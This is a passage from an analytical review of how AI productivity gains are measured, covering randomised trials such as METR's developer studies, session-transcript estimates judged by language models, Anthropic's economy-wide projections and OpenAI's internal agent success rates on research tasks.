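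Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, the ones who remain gain less than average, and the trial underestimates the speedup.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has two tasks of that kind and eight that take 2 hours with or without AI. The whole list takes 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, an uplift of 2.8x. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial measures an uplift of 1x. Randomisation does not correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

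METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably made both problems worse, because it gave developers less reason to work without AI. METR thinks rising expectations of AI matter more, but the cut also complicates the comparison with 2025, since it caused some of the change in who took part.

Other developers submitted tasks but left some unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks in that group. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest by hand, the average time without AI is too short, and the speedup again looks smaller than it is.

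Working on several tasks at once can bias the result in either direction. By late 2025 many developers gave a task to an AI agent, a program that works through many steps by itself, and did something else until it finished. Suppose the agent runs for 3 hours and the developer spends 20 minutes instructing it and checking the result. Reporting 3 hours makes AI look slower than it was for the developer, while reporting 20 minutes leaves out the effort of switching back and forth. In the condition without AI, a developer who supervises agents on other tasks while doing the assigned task by hand will take longer over it, which makes AI look better. METR concluded that the reported times were unreliable for developers who worked this way.

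The direction of any bias from differences in quality is just as hard to determine. Some developers said that their finished work differed in code quality, or in how much testing and documentation it had, depending on whether they had used AI. The time saved would understate the gain if the work done with AI had extra tests, and overstate it if the code was worse.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers and only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. It notes that refusing and withholding seem to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. However, the method misses the heaviest users of AI, who are often the ones of most interest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

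### Differences between tasks and between developers

The argument that the trial underestimates the speedup assumes that people who expect a lot from AI gain more from it. The 2025 results give some reason to doubt this, because those developers expected to save time but lost it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the published data, allows a partial test. It estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which the developer had forecast, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest.

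Developers seem to know something about where AI helps, even if they overestimate how much, but the evidence is thin. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying other approaches, partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no confidence intervals. A separate model that let the effect vary between developers gave an average effect of 7% and a maximum of 25%.

TFD also roughly estimated the effect of the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that those gained about as much as the highest estimates in the sample. This gave a speedup of about 20%. But this method can't extrapolate far beyond the data. If the withheld tasks take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, they are unlike anything in the sample, and the true speedup could be much higher.

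### Trials on scientific tasks

A researcher can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by assigning the tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this for one kind of scientific work, rerunning a published paper's code to see whether it gives the published result. The study used one result from each of 20 papers, half in machine learning and half in social science. Five of its authors, all experienced in such work, attempted 10 papers each, 5 by hand and 5 with an AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each paper had at least one attempt by hand and one with the agent. The 50 sessions were limited to three hours each.

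A regression that allowed for differences between papers and between people estimated that sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. Five of the 25 sessions by hand reached the time limit and none of the sessions with the agent did, so the true ratio is probably higher. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did everything after the person had started it. The person could have done other work while it ran, which the ratio also leaves out.

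The design has several weaknesses. The participants were authors of the study and knew when they were using AI. They timed the work but did not independently check whether each answer was correct, although for 18 of the 20 papers at least one attempt matched the published figure. They selected papers whose code would probably run in under 45 minutes, which excludes much of the literature. A person who reruns a paper by hand also learns how it works, and timing the task does not measure that.

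A larger trial of similar work found no gain from AI. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that reproduced results from social science journals, looked for coding errors and proposed further checks. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, compared with 91% for teams using ChatGPT as an assistant. Teams that left ChatGPT to work with little oversight reproduced 37% and took longer. Teams without AI also found significantly more major errors than teams using ChatGPT as an assistant.

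The age of the AI probably accounts for much of the difference. Brodeur and colleagues released their results in 2025 as a working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, so they tested an older ChatGPT, while GPT-5.4 could install software and run code by itself. The two trials also measured different things. In Brodeur's trial, teams without AI already reproduced results 94% of the time, which left AI almost no room to improve the success rate. AI could still save them hours, but it made them worse at finding errors.

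*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found a small and uncertain gain in laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. It randomly assigned each person to use the internet with or without AI models for the whole period, and measured whether they succeeded at the tasks rather than how fast they worked.

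Four people in the AI group and five in the group without AI completed the central sequence of three tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. AI helped much less with assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the correct ones no more often. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

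Participants' beliefs about AI's help changed differently in this trial than in METR's. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Unlike METR's developers, these participants could see whether their cells had died.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

Random assignment determines who is allowed to use AI, so the difference between the two groups is the effect of access, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. It is smaller than the effect of using AI if some people with permission don't use it or some without permission do.

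In METR's 2025 trial, the developer never prompted a model in 16.4% of the usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed. In 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, or about 6%, the developer used it anyway. Permission therefore changed whether the developer used AI in roughly 78% of tasks. If permission affected completion time only by changing use, dividing the estimated effect by 0.78 gives the effect of use on those tasks. On the logarithmic scale of METR's regression, this turns the 19% slowdown into about 25%. The adjustment is rough because the 16.4% is based only on prompting and leaves out AI autocomplete, which developers used on most tasks with AI allowed.

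The gap can be much wider when a trial only offers AI to people. In 2024, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, took 31,020 preprints (papers made public before peer review) and sent authors AI-written comments on about half of them. Within a month, papers whose authors were sent comments had 12.55% more revisions than the rest, or about 4.5 per hundred papers instead of 4. This average includes papers whose authors never opened the message. If only one author in five had read the comments, the effect on those authors' papers would be five times as large. Because the other authors got no message, the trial can't fully separate the effect of the comments from the effect of being reminded of one's paper. The team doubts that a reminder explains the result, since the extra revisions tended to change content more than wording.

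A company deciding whether to pay for AI tools needs to know the effect of access, since it can't ensure that its staff use them well. Someone interested in what AI does for the people who rely on it needs the effect of use instead. Comparing heavy users with light users does not reliably measure that effect, because people choose how much to use AI. In the biology trial, participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. That could be because more use does not help, or because people who were struggling asked more questions.

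Keeping AI away from the comparison group has become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, notes that search engines include AI, participants can use it after hours, and those who know each other can pass on its answers. All of these make the two groups more alike, so the measured effect shrinks. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the comparison group still reported using it occasionally. Nadgir and colleagues had people add a term to every Google search to suppress the AI summary, while METR did not restrict search engines.

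Even a perfectly clean comparison now measures something different from what it did in 2025. Becker and colleagues pointed out that developers who have worked with agents for a year, and have to stop for the trial, may have lost some skill at working by hand. The trial then measures the productivity lost when AI is taken away, which can be larger than the gain from introducing it. Forecasters who use this figure as the uplift over a world without AI would then overstate the gain. So trials on habitual users can miss the tasks with the largest gains and exaggerate the gains on the tasks they include.

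### Randomising tasks, people, periods or teams

Researchers can also randomise units larger than a task. Larger units capture more of AI's effects, but there are fewer of them to compare.

| Unit randomised | Includes learning? | Includes effects on colleagues? | Includes parallel work? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | No | No | No | People do about half their tasks without AI |
| People | Yes, if the trial is long | No | Yes | It takes many people, and half of them give up AI throughout |
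| Periods | Only within a period | No | Mostly | Effects carry over into the next period |
| Teams | Yes, if the trial is long | Inside the team | Yes | Each team counts as roughly one observation |

Randomising tasks needs few participants because each person serves as their own comparison. In 2025, METR detected a 19% change with sixteen developers. The method works badly when people run several tasks at the same time, because the tasks are no longer separate. It also can't show learning, because what developers learn while using AI carries over to later tasks they do without it.

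Randomising people instead of tasks solves these problems, and participants can't withhold a task so that they can use AI on it. METR has considered this design but expects that more people would refuse, since half the volunteers would have to give up AI entirely, and that it would detect effects less reliably. The biology trial shows how imprecise a person-level design can be. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions with 153 people, but its main result rests on the nine who completed the central sequence. Participants could also postpone one task to work on another, so Hong and colleagues treat the time to finish each task only as a sign of overall efficiency, although this parallel work did not invalidate the comparison.

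In a trial that randomises periods, each person might work with AI in some weeks and without it in others, in random order. A week is long enough to include running several agents and choosing what to work on. But periods can affect each other. Code that an agent wrote in one week still helps in a following week without AI, which makes AI look less useful than it is. A researcher who knows that AI will be back on Monday may save suitable tasks for then, which makes it look more useful than it is. Longer periods reduce both errors, but the trial then has fewer periods.

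Randomising whole teams matters because one person's faster work can create more work for others. If a developer with AI writes twice as many changes, colleagues have to review them, and a trial that randomises tasks or people leaves out the reviewers' extra time or counts it in the wrong group. Randomising teams keeps that time in the group that caused it. Teams can also differ in how they share the tool. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) reports an experiment with 435 people in 122 teams, which had no AI, one shared ChatGPT account or one for each member. The drawback is a smaller sample, since 288 researchers in Brodeur's trial formed only 103 teams, spread over three conditions.

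Few research groups have run such a trial on their own work. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a more typical exercise, in which 12 researchers used AI for a 100-minute session with no comparison group. The organisers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of time pressure or clearly assigned roles. They call for repeated sessions at several organisations, with researchers using AI individually, sharing it or working without it, and independent judges rating the quality of the research.

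Such trials also lack common rules. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the evaluation of advanced AI has virtually no established standards of good practice, and organisations disagree about what "uplift" means. One definition covers any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the British government's AI Safety Institute used the term for help that AI might give people trying to do harm.

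## Estimates from the records of working sessions

Randomised trials need participants willing to give up AI for part of their work, and many people now refuse. Researchers can instead study records of ordinary work. A coding agent saves a transcript of every session, with the person's messages, the agent's actions and the time of each. The transcript does not show how long the same work would have taken without AI, so someone has to estimate that.

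In early 2026, METR tried using a language model to estimate AI's effect on productivity from session transcripts, as a cheaper alternative to trials. Seven of its technical staff had produced the 5,305 transcripts in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Calculating the time-savings factor

METR calculated a factor for each person on each day:

time-savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

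To measure the time spent with AI, METR divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. For a person who typed at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:41, METR counted 20 minutes. If the person typed in three sessions during the same window, METR counted the window once.

Two models produced the estimate of time without AI. GPT-4o first condensed the agent's actions into short summaries but kept the code changes in full. GPT-5 then acted as the judge. It read the condensed transcript, decided which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. METR instructed the judge to count no time for:

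- work that the user rejected
- work that the user abandoned in favour of something else
- setting up and managing agents, which nobody working by hand would need to do
- the agent's explanations of its own new code, and its repairs to trivial bugs it had introduced.

Failed work lowers the factor because the user's time on it still counts. Suppose someone spends two hours with an agent on a feature that would have taken 10 hours by hand, and a third hour on another feature that never works. The factor for the day is 10 / 3, or 3.3x, compared with 5x for the successful feature alone.

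### How accurate the judge is

METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken without AI, and one did the same for another eight, using only the resulting code and task descriptions. On average, the judge's estimates were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human ones, though some were further off. The correlation between the two was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale.

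A judge's time estimates can correlate highly with human estimates and still be too high or too low. If a judge doubled every human estimate, the correlation would be perfect and every time-savings factor would be twice as high. METR's judge erred in that direction, giving longer times than the humans in most of the 34 cases.

The human figures are estimates too, since nobody did the work by hand. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), from which METR took its definition of the factor, tested estimates against recorded times. It used 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects whose developers had forecast how long each task would take and then tracked the time. The developers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with the tracked times, again on a logarithmic scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates, based only on each task's title and description,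 had a correlation of 0.46. METR's 0.83 is higher than both, but it measures agreement with people's estimates, and the developers' 0.67 suggests that such estimates match real times only moderately well.

Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated how long long ones take. If other judges do the same, the factor will be too high for people who use AI for small jobs and too low for people who use it for projects lasting weeks.

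The estimates also depend on which model is the judge. Epoch AI applied METR's approach to merged pull requests in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges. Their estimates agreed closely on which pull requests were larger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but much less on the number of hours. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the same day's work could give a factor of 4x with one judge and 10x with another. In a check on 20 pull requests, letting the models reason at length changed the median estimate by only about 10%.

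METR thinks its estimates are good enough to tell 1x, 10x and 100x apart. They can also show whether one person's factor is rising, if the judge stays the same and its errors do not change as the work changes.

### The results and the effect of running several agents

The factors for the seven staff members ranged from 2.1x to 11.6x. Allowing for variation between days, METR gave the range as about 1.5x to 13x. People with higher concurrency, METR's term for the number of active agents per person, tended to have higher factors.

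| Staff member | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Main agents running at once, on average | Time-savings factor | Factor divided by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 2.32 | 11.6x | 5.0 |
| B | 4.1 | 1.52 | 6.3x | 4.2 |
| C | 3.9 | 1.40 | 5.1x | 3.6 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.17 | 3.9x | 3.3 |
| E | 3.0 | 1.19 | 3.3x | 2.8 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2x | 2.5 |
| G | 1.3 | 1.05 | 2.1x | 2.0 |

The last column is a rough calculation from METR's figures. If concurrency explained the whole difference between people, the numbers in that column would be about equal. They range from 2.0 to 5.0, which is much narrower than the range of the factors themselves, so concurrency may account for a good part of the spread. But the heavier users also got more done per agent, perhaps because they were more skilled or had work that suited agents better. Seven people are too few to tell, and METR does not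 claim that concurrency causes the higher factors.

Staff member A often has more than ten terminal sessions open. He writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the result, so an agent can sometimes work alone for one to three hours while he starts others. Multiplying his daily hours by his factor gives about 130 hours of unassisted work per day, more than three ordinary working weeks. This is a reasonable estimate of how long an engineer would need to reproduce everything his agents made, but it is much less believable as a measure of how much more useful he was.

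Concurrency also makes the time spent with AI hard to define. Suppose a researcher starts three agents at 9:00, sends each a correction at 9:50 and has all three results at 10:00. Each result would have taken two hours by hand, six hours in total. Adding up the lengths of the three sessions gives three hours and a factor of 2x. The elapsed time is one hour, which gives 6x. METR's method counts only the ten-minute windows in which the researcher typed. There were two, so the time is 20 minutes and the factor is 18x.

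The right estimate depends on what the researcher did between 9:10 and 9:50. If they read the agents' output, they spent the full hour on the work, and 6x is correct. If they wrote an unrelated paper without distraction, they spent only 20 minutes on the agents. METR's method gives the same estimate in both cases, because reading produces no typed messages. It can also overcount time, since a single five-second message counts as 10 minutes.

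Reading is a growing part of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If people read much of this output without typing, METR's windows miss more of their time as agents run for longer, and the factor rises because that time goes uncounted.

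How much this matters depends on how many people work this way. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, counted overlapping Codex runs during one week in June. Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% had at least five agents running at once at some point, and only 10.7% never ran two at once. Among users outside the company, about two-thirds never ran two at once.

Johnston and colleagues also added up the time that agents were active, counting overlapping runs separately. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent activity in a day, while employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours. A figure above 24 hours can't measure the person's time, so dividing by it would not give a time-savings factor. The three ways of counting would have given similar answers for most outside users in mid-2026, but they can differ by a factor of nine for the heaviest users, as in the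 example.

Trials have the same difficulty, but transcripts at least preserve the overlap, so an analyst can recalculate the factor under another definition.

### Why METR calls the factor a soft upper bound

METR believes the seven people's true uplift was substantially lower than their time-savings factors, partly because of task substitution. The judge estimates how long everything the agent did would take by hand, including tasks people would not have done without AI. For the person who estimated eight pieces of work from the finished code, 3.5 of them, making up about 47% of the estimated time without AI, would not have existed without AI. If those were worth nothing, a 4x factor would shrink to about 2.1x. They were presumably worth something, so the true figure lies between 2.1x and 4x.

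The judge's baseline is another source of error. METR asked it how long tasks would take an experienced software engineer, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in. If a task takes a typical engineer eight hours, a specialist four hours, and the specialist with AI one hour, the judge's estimate is an 8x speedup, while the specialist's actual speedup is 4x.

The judge also evaluates each transcript separately and tends to count a session as successful when the user leaves without complaining. If an agent builds a feature that does not work, and the user quits without comment and has another agent rebuild it the next day, the judge may count the feature twice. It can also miss that a later session undid earlier progress. Work that exists only because of the agent, such as breaking a job into small steps that a person would skip, is hard to exclude from the estimate.

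METR checked the factors by asking several staff members how many times faster they had completed a day's Claude Code work, either at the end of that day or at the start of the next. Every answer was below the factor calculated for that person. Developers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated their speedup, so if the same bias applied here, even these answers would be too high.

All of these problems concern the work done with Claude Code. The remaining one concerns the rest of the day, because people use an agent where they expect it to help and do other things without it. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at 4x and four hours in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours without AI, and the meetings would still have taken four:

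(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2.5x

This is an uplift on new tasks, because the four hours are a share of the researcher's current day. It still counts any Cadillac tasks at their full estimated time. If 47% of the estimated coding time was for worthless extras, the day would hold about 12.5 hours' worth of useful work instead of 20, and the uplift would be about 1.6x.

METR calls the upper bound soft because some of the study's omissions could make it too low. The study left out other coding agents and chatbots, so a person who gained even more from those could have an overall speedup above the coding factor. If the researcher replaced two hours of meetings with chatbot work at 20x, the total would be 7.25x. METR thinks this is unlikely for the staff it studied.

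### From conversations to the whole economy

Anthropic's 2025 study, by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, applied the same ratio to 100,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot about work ranging from legal questions to menu planning.

For each conversation, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional with the relevant skills and background information would need for the tasks. It also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including time for reading, thinking and checking. Both parts of the ratio were therefore model estimates, whereas METR could use message times for one of them. Two versions of the question about professionals gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.89, which shows that the estimates are stable, though they could still be wrong.

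Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%, a 5x speedup. The savings varied greatly by task. Checking diagnostic images took only 20% less time, while users finished some curriculum planning in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would have taken 4.5 hours without AI.

Anthropic then estimated what these savings would mean for the US economy, in four steps:

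1. Claude assigned each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. The study took the median time estimates for each task.
2. Claude estimated what share of the working week people in each occupation spend on each task. For programmers, it put writing and maintaining code at 23%.
3. The study weighted each task by this share and by the occupation's share of all US wages.
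4. It multiplied each weight by the logarithm of the task's speedup and added up the results, counting tasks that did not appear in the sample as no gain.

In METR's short version of the calculation, Claude regularly helps with tasks that make up about 11% of US work, weighted by wages, and makes them five times as fast, so the productivity gain is roughly 0.11 × ln(5), or 0.18. If the economy takes ten years to adopt AI fully, the gain is about 1.8% a year. US labour productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019, so the growth rate would double.

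Anthropic presents this as an exercise, not a forecast, because it assumes universal adoption and no improvement in AI. It also warns that the 80% is probably too high, because the transcripts leave out the time people spend checking and finishing Claude's work elsewhere. Earlier randomised trials found time savings of 14% to 56%, and in some cases a loss of time.

### Shifts inside an occupational category

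METR mainly objects to treating each O*NET task as one kind of work, which is the same mistake as treating an engineer's routine and hard pull requests alike. A task such as preparing memos, reports and letters covers many kinds of work, and people may have moved towards those that AI does fastest.

Suppose an office worker with a 40-hour week spends four hours on such documents, one on routine memos and three on a difficult report. AI makes the memos five times as fast to write and does not help with the report. The worker still spends an hour a week on memos but now writes five times as many. Every conversation with Claude shows a 5x speedup, and these documents still take 10% of the week, so Anthropic's method would calculate a gain of 0.10 × ln(5), or about 16% of the worker's output. But memos take only 2.5% of the week, and the same formula applied to them alone gives about 4%. The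 true gain would be smaller still if nobody needed the extra memos.

This is why METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, even though it starts from the tasks people did before AI, which would normally produce a lower bound. METR argues that if people shift enough within categories, a speedup of any size in the conversations could come with almost no gain in value. The gain could therefore be much smaller than 1.8% a year, but whether it is remains unknown because nobody has measured how much people shift.

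In January 2026, four months before METR's note, Anthropic's economists made two corrections to the estimate. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used a million chatbot conversations and a million records from companies that connect their own software to Claude.

Appel and colleagues first adjusted for failed tasks. Claude rated its work as successful in 67% of the conversations and 49% of the company records. They multiplied the logarithm of each task's speedup by its success rate, so a 5x speedup that succeeds 67% of the time counts as about 2.9x. This lowered the estimated gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with the chatbot data and 1.0 with the company data.

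The second correction was for how easily workers can replace one task with another. The original calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, where the slow tasks hold back the rest of the job, the gain is 0.7 to 0.9 points a year before the correction for failure. At 1.5, where workers can specialise in what AI does fastest, it is 2.2 to 2.6.

Neither correction resolves METR's objection. Appel and colleagues let workers move between O*NET tasks, but they still assume that all work within one task speeds up equally. The office worker's memos and report would still be a single item with a 5x speedup. Finer categories would help only if the data also included the work in each category that people do without Claude.

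The result also depends heavily on which tasks the analyst includes. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. They chose this threshold because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points, so the agreement between the two studies does not independently confirm that figure. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimated gain to about 5 points a year. The threshold matters so much because very few people may use Claude for a task that appears only 15 times in a million conversations, yet the method treats everyone in the occupation as using it.

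### What is missing from the records

Session records leave out the work that people do without AI. They also may not reveal improvements in models. Appel and colleagues note that users may give a new model harder work, so the success rate could stay the same even though the model is more useful.

Session records often leave out even some of the work done with AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, excludes sessions that run without a person, which make up a substantial share of use. These sessions may save a great deal of time, but they contain no typed messages that could be used to measure how long a person spent.

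Rework is also hard to see in these records, because code can fail a week after a session that ended well, and someone else then has to fix it. In the Claude Code study, the success rate depended heavily on the definition of success. A model that read the transcripts judged that users in software jobs had at least partial success in 89% of sessions that changed code. Only 34% were judged a full success and also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. The other sessions did not necessarily fail, since many successful ones leave no such evidence. But METR's judge counts a request as successful when the user moves on without complaint, so METR's estimates may include a good deal of untested work.

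Most records do not show whether anyone used the output. Anthropic (2026) found that 93% of the chatbot and office-assistant conversations it classified for its June report on AI use produced something, such as a document, an explanation or a piece of code. To learn about effects outside the sessions, it had to survey users and link about 9,700 sets of answers to their usage data. Epoch AI partly solves the problem by using merged pull requests, because a team has accepted the code and the judge sees only the final version. However, a pull request does not record how many hours the person spent, so the work can be estimated but not divided by the time it took.

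Staff member A's session with the highest factor, among those METR examined, contained two typed messages. He asked an agent to evaluate 23 tools for building knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) against a list of requirements. The judge estimated this would have taken 785 minutes by hand, 196 times the roughly four minutes METR attributed to him. The transcript does not show whether he then chose one of the tools.

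## Task-by-task records inside AI companies

An AI company has records of its researchers' sessions with coding agents, the code they merged, the logs of their training runs and their messages about the results. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used internal records to estimate which research tasks their agents can complete. Making such an estimate requires a list of the tasks.

### Dividing research into tasks

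The O*NET database, which Anthropic used to sort chatbot conversations, is too coarse for recording AI researchers' work task by task. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier AI company, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks. One of them, analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe nearly everything such a researcher does.

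Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list, with more than 60 tasks in six phases:

- Decide: choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: develop research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: write code and assemble datasets.
- Run: carry out training and evaluation runs, and keep the hardware and live services working.
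- Analyse: interpret experiments, models and other people's work.
- Communicate: report findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

The phases have subcategories. The "Run" phase, for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large computer clusters and keeping the service for users reliable. Epoch AI split a task if AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It considered sorting tasks by stage of model development instead, but a task such as writing experiment code would then have appeared under several stages.

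It also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. A 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings "quite subjective".

Such a list does not show how much time each task takes. Suppose AI took over 40 of 60 tasks, and those 40 had filled a tenth of researchers' hours. AI would have automated two-thirds of the list, but the uplift on the old mix of work would be at most 1.11x.

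The list also describes research as people do it today. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can communicate in other ways, and that they might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. People also take up new tasks because of AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so a list of its engineers' earlier tasks would not have included it.

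Task-by-task records also leave out the work of fitting tasks together. A researcher may have to coordinate five projects at once with no clear criterion of success, and that work is hard to describe as one task or divide into several.

### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) applied Epoch AI's phases to the company's own coding agents. OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, by type of work. Token use grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs then increased notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share.

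Token counts measure how much the agents wrote but not whether it was useful, so OpenAI estimated success by having another AI agent classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated. OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, based on an estimate of how long each would have taken a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

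Leaving out uncertain cases can make the reported success rate too high or too low. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

As with METR's transcript judge, the estimated hours may be too high for specialists. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 2-hour task in METR's own tests is one that a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could finish in two hours.

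The September report counted a task as a success even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks worth four to eight hours. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November, gives the success rate without human intervention. It also uses an updated method, so its figures are not directly comparable with September's.

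### Success by length and type of task

OpenAI estimates that AI's success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. If researchers still had to step in on half of the successful longer tasks, about 70% of the longer tasks succeeded in October, with or without help.

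Rates varied far more between types of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the period as 1 August to 18 October. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the figures for technical questions and for environments, the simulated settings in which a model trains or takes tests.

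| Type of task | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports completion rates by phase of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These averages hide differences between neighbouring steps, such as launching a training run (35%) and monitoring one (79%). If an agent had to launch a run, monitor it and analyse the results without help, and the three outcomes were independent, it would complete the whole sequence about 16% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58).

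Leaving an agent to work unsupervised requires a success rate higher than 46%. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% only on tasks that take a human about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which has published similar data. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and errors in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark put the task length at 80% success at 33 times OpenAI's figure.

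Part of this gap comes from the measurements. Benchmark tasks are clearly defined and automatically scored, and their human times describe people new to the work, who can take up to ten times as long as a specialist. In OpenAI's figures, a researcher's correction halfway through may also count against the agent even if the final result was good. Still, the company's records matter more for uplift because they show how agents do on the requests researchers actually make, including badly specified ones.

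### When the mix of tasks changes

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not account for all of the rise in success. A change in the mix of tasks can double the average success even if the agents do not improve on any task.

Suppose researchers delegate 100 jobs a month to AI agents, which succeed at 80% of monitoring jobs and 10% of coding jobs. In March, the researchers delegate 20 monitoring jobs and 80 coding jobs. By October, they have learned where agents are reliable and delegate 50 of each. In a third month, better agents succeed at 90% of monitoring jobs and 20% of coding jobs, and the researchers respond by delegating mostly coding.

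| Month | Monitoring jobs done | Coding jobs done | Overall success | Success at March's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24% | 24% |
| October | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% | 24% |
| Third month | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 27% | 34% |

The overall success rate nearly doubles when the agents have not improved, then drops when they have. The last column avoids both errors by applying each month's success rates to March's mix of tasks. It would still not show a shift towards simpler coding jobs, just as O*NET categories do not show a shift towards routine memos.

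OpenAI's data suggest that the mix of tasks changed. Monitoring and technical help grew notably between January and August and had the highest success rates in autumn, which would have raised the average success rate. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would have lowered it. Comparing tasks with similar estimated human hours removes some of the effect of longer tasks, but none of the effect of a shift from coding to monitoring within the same range of hours.

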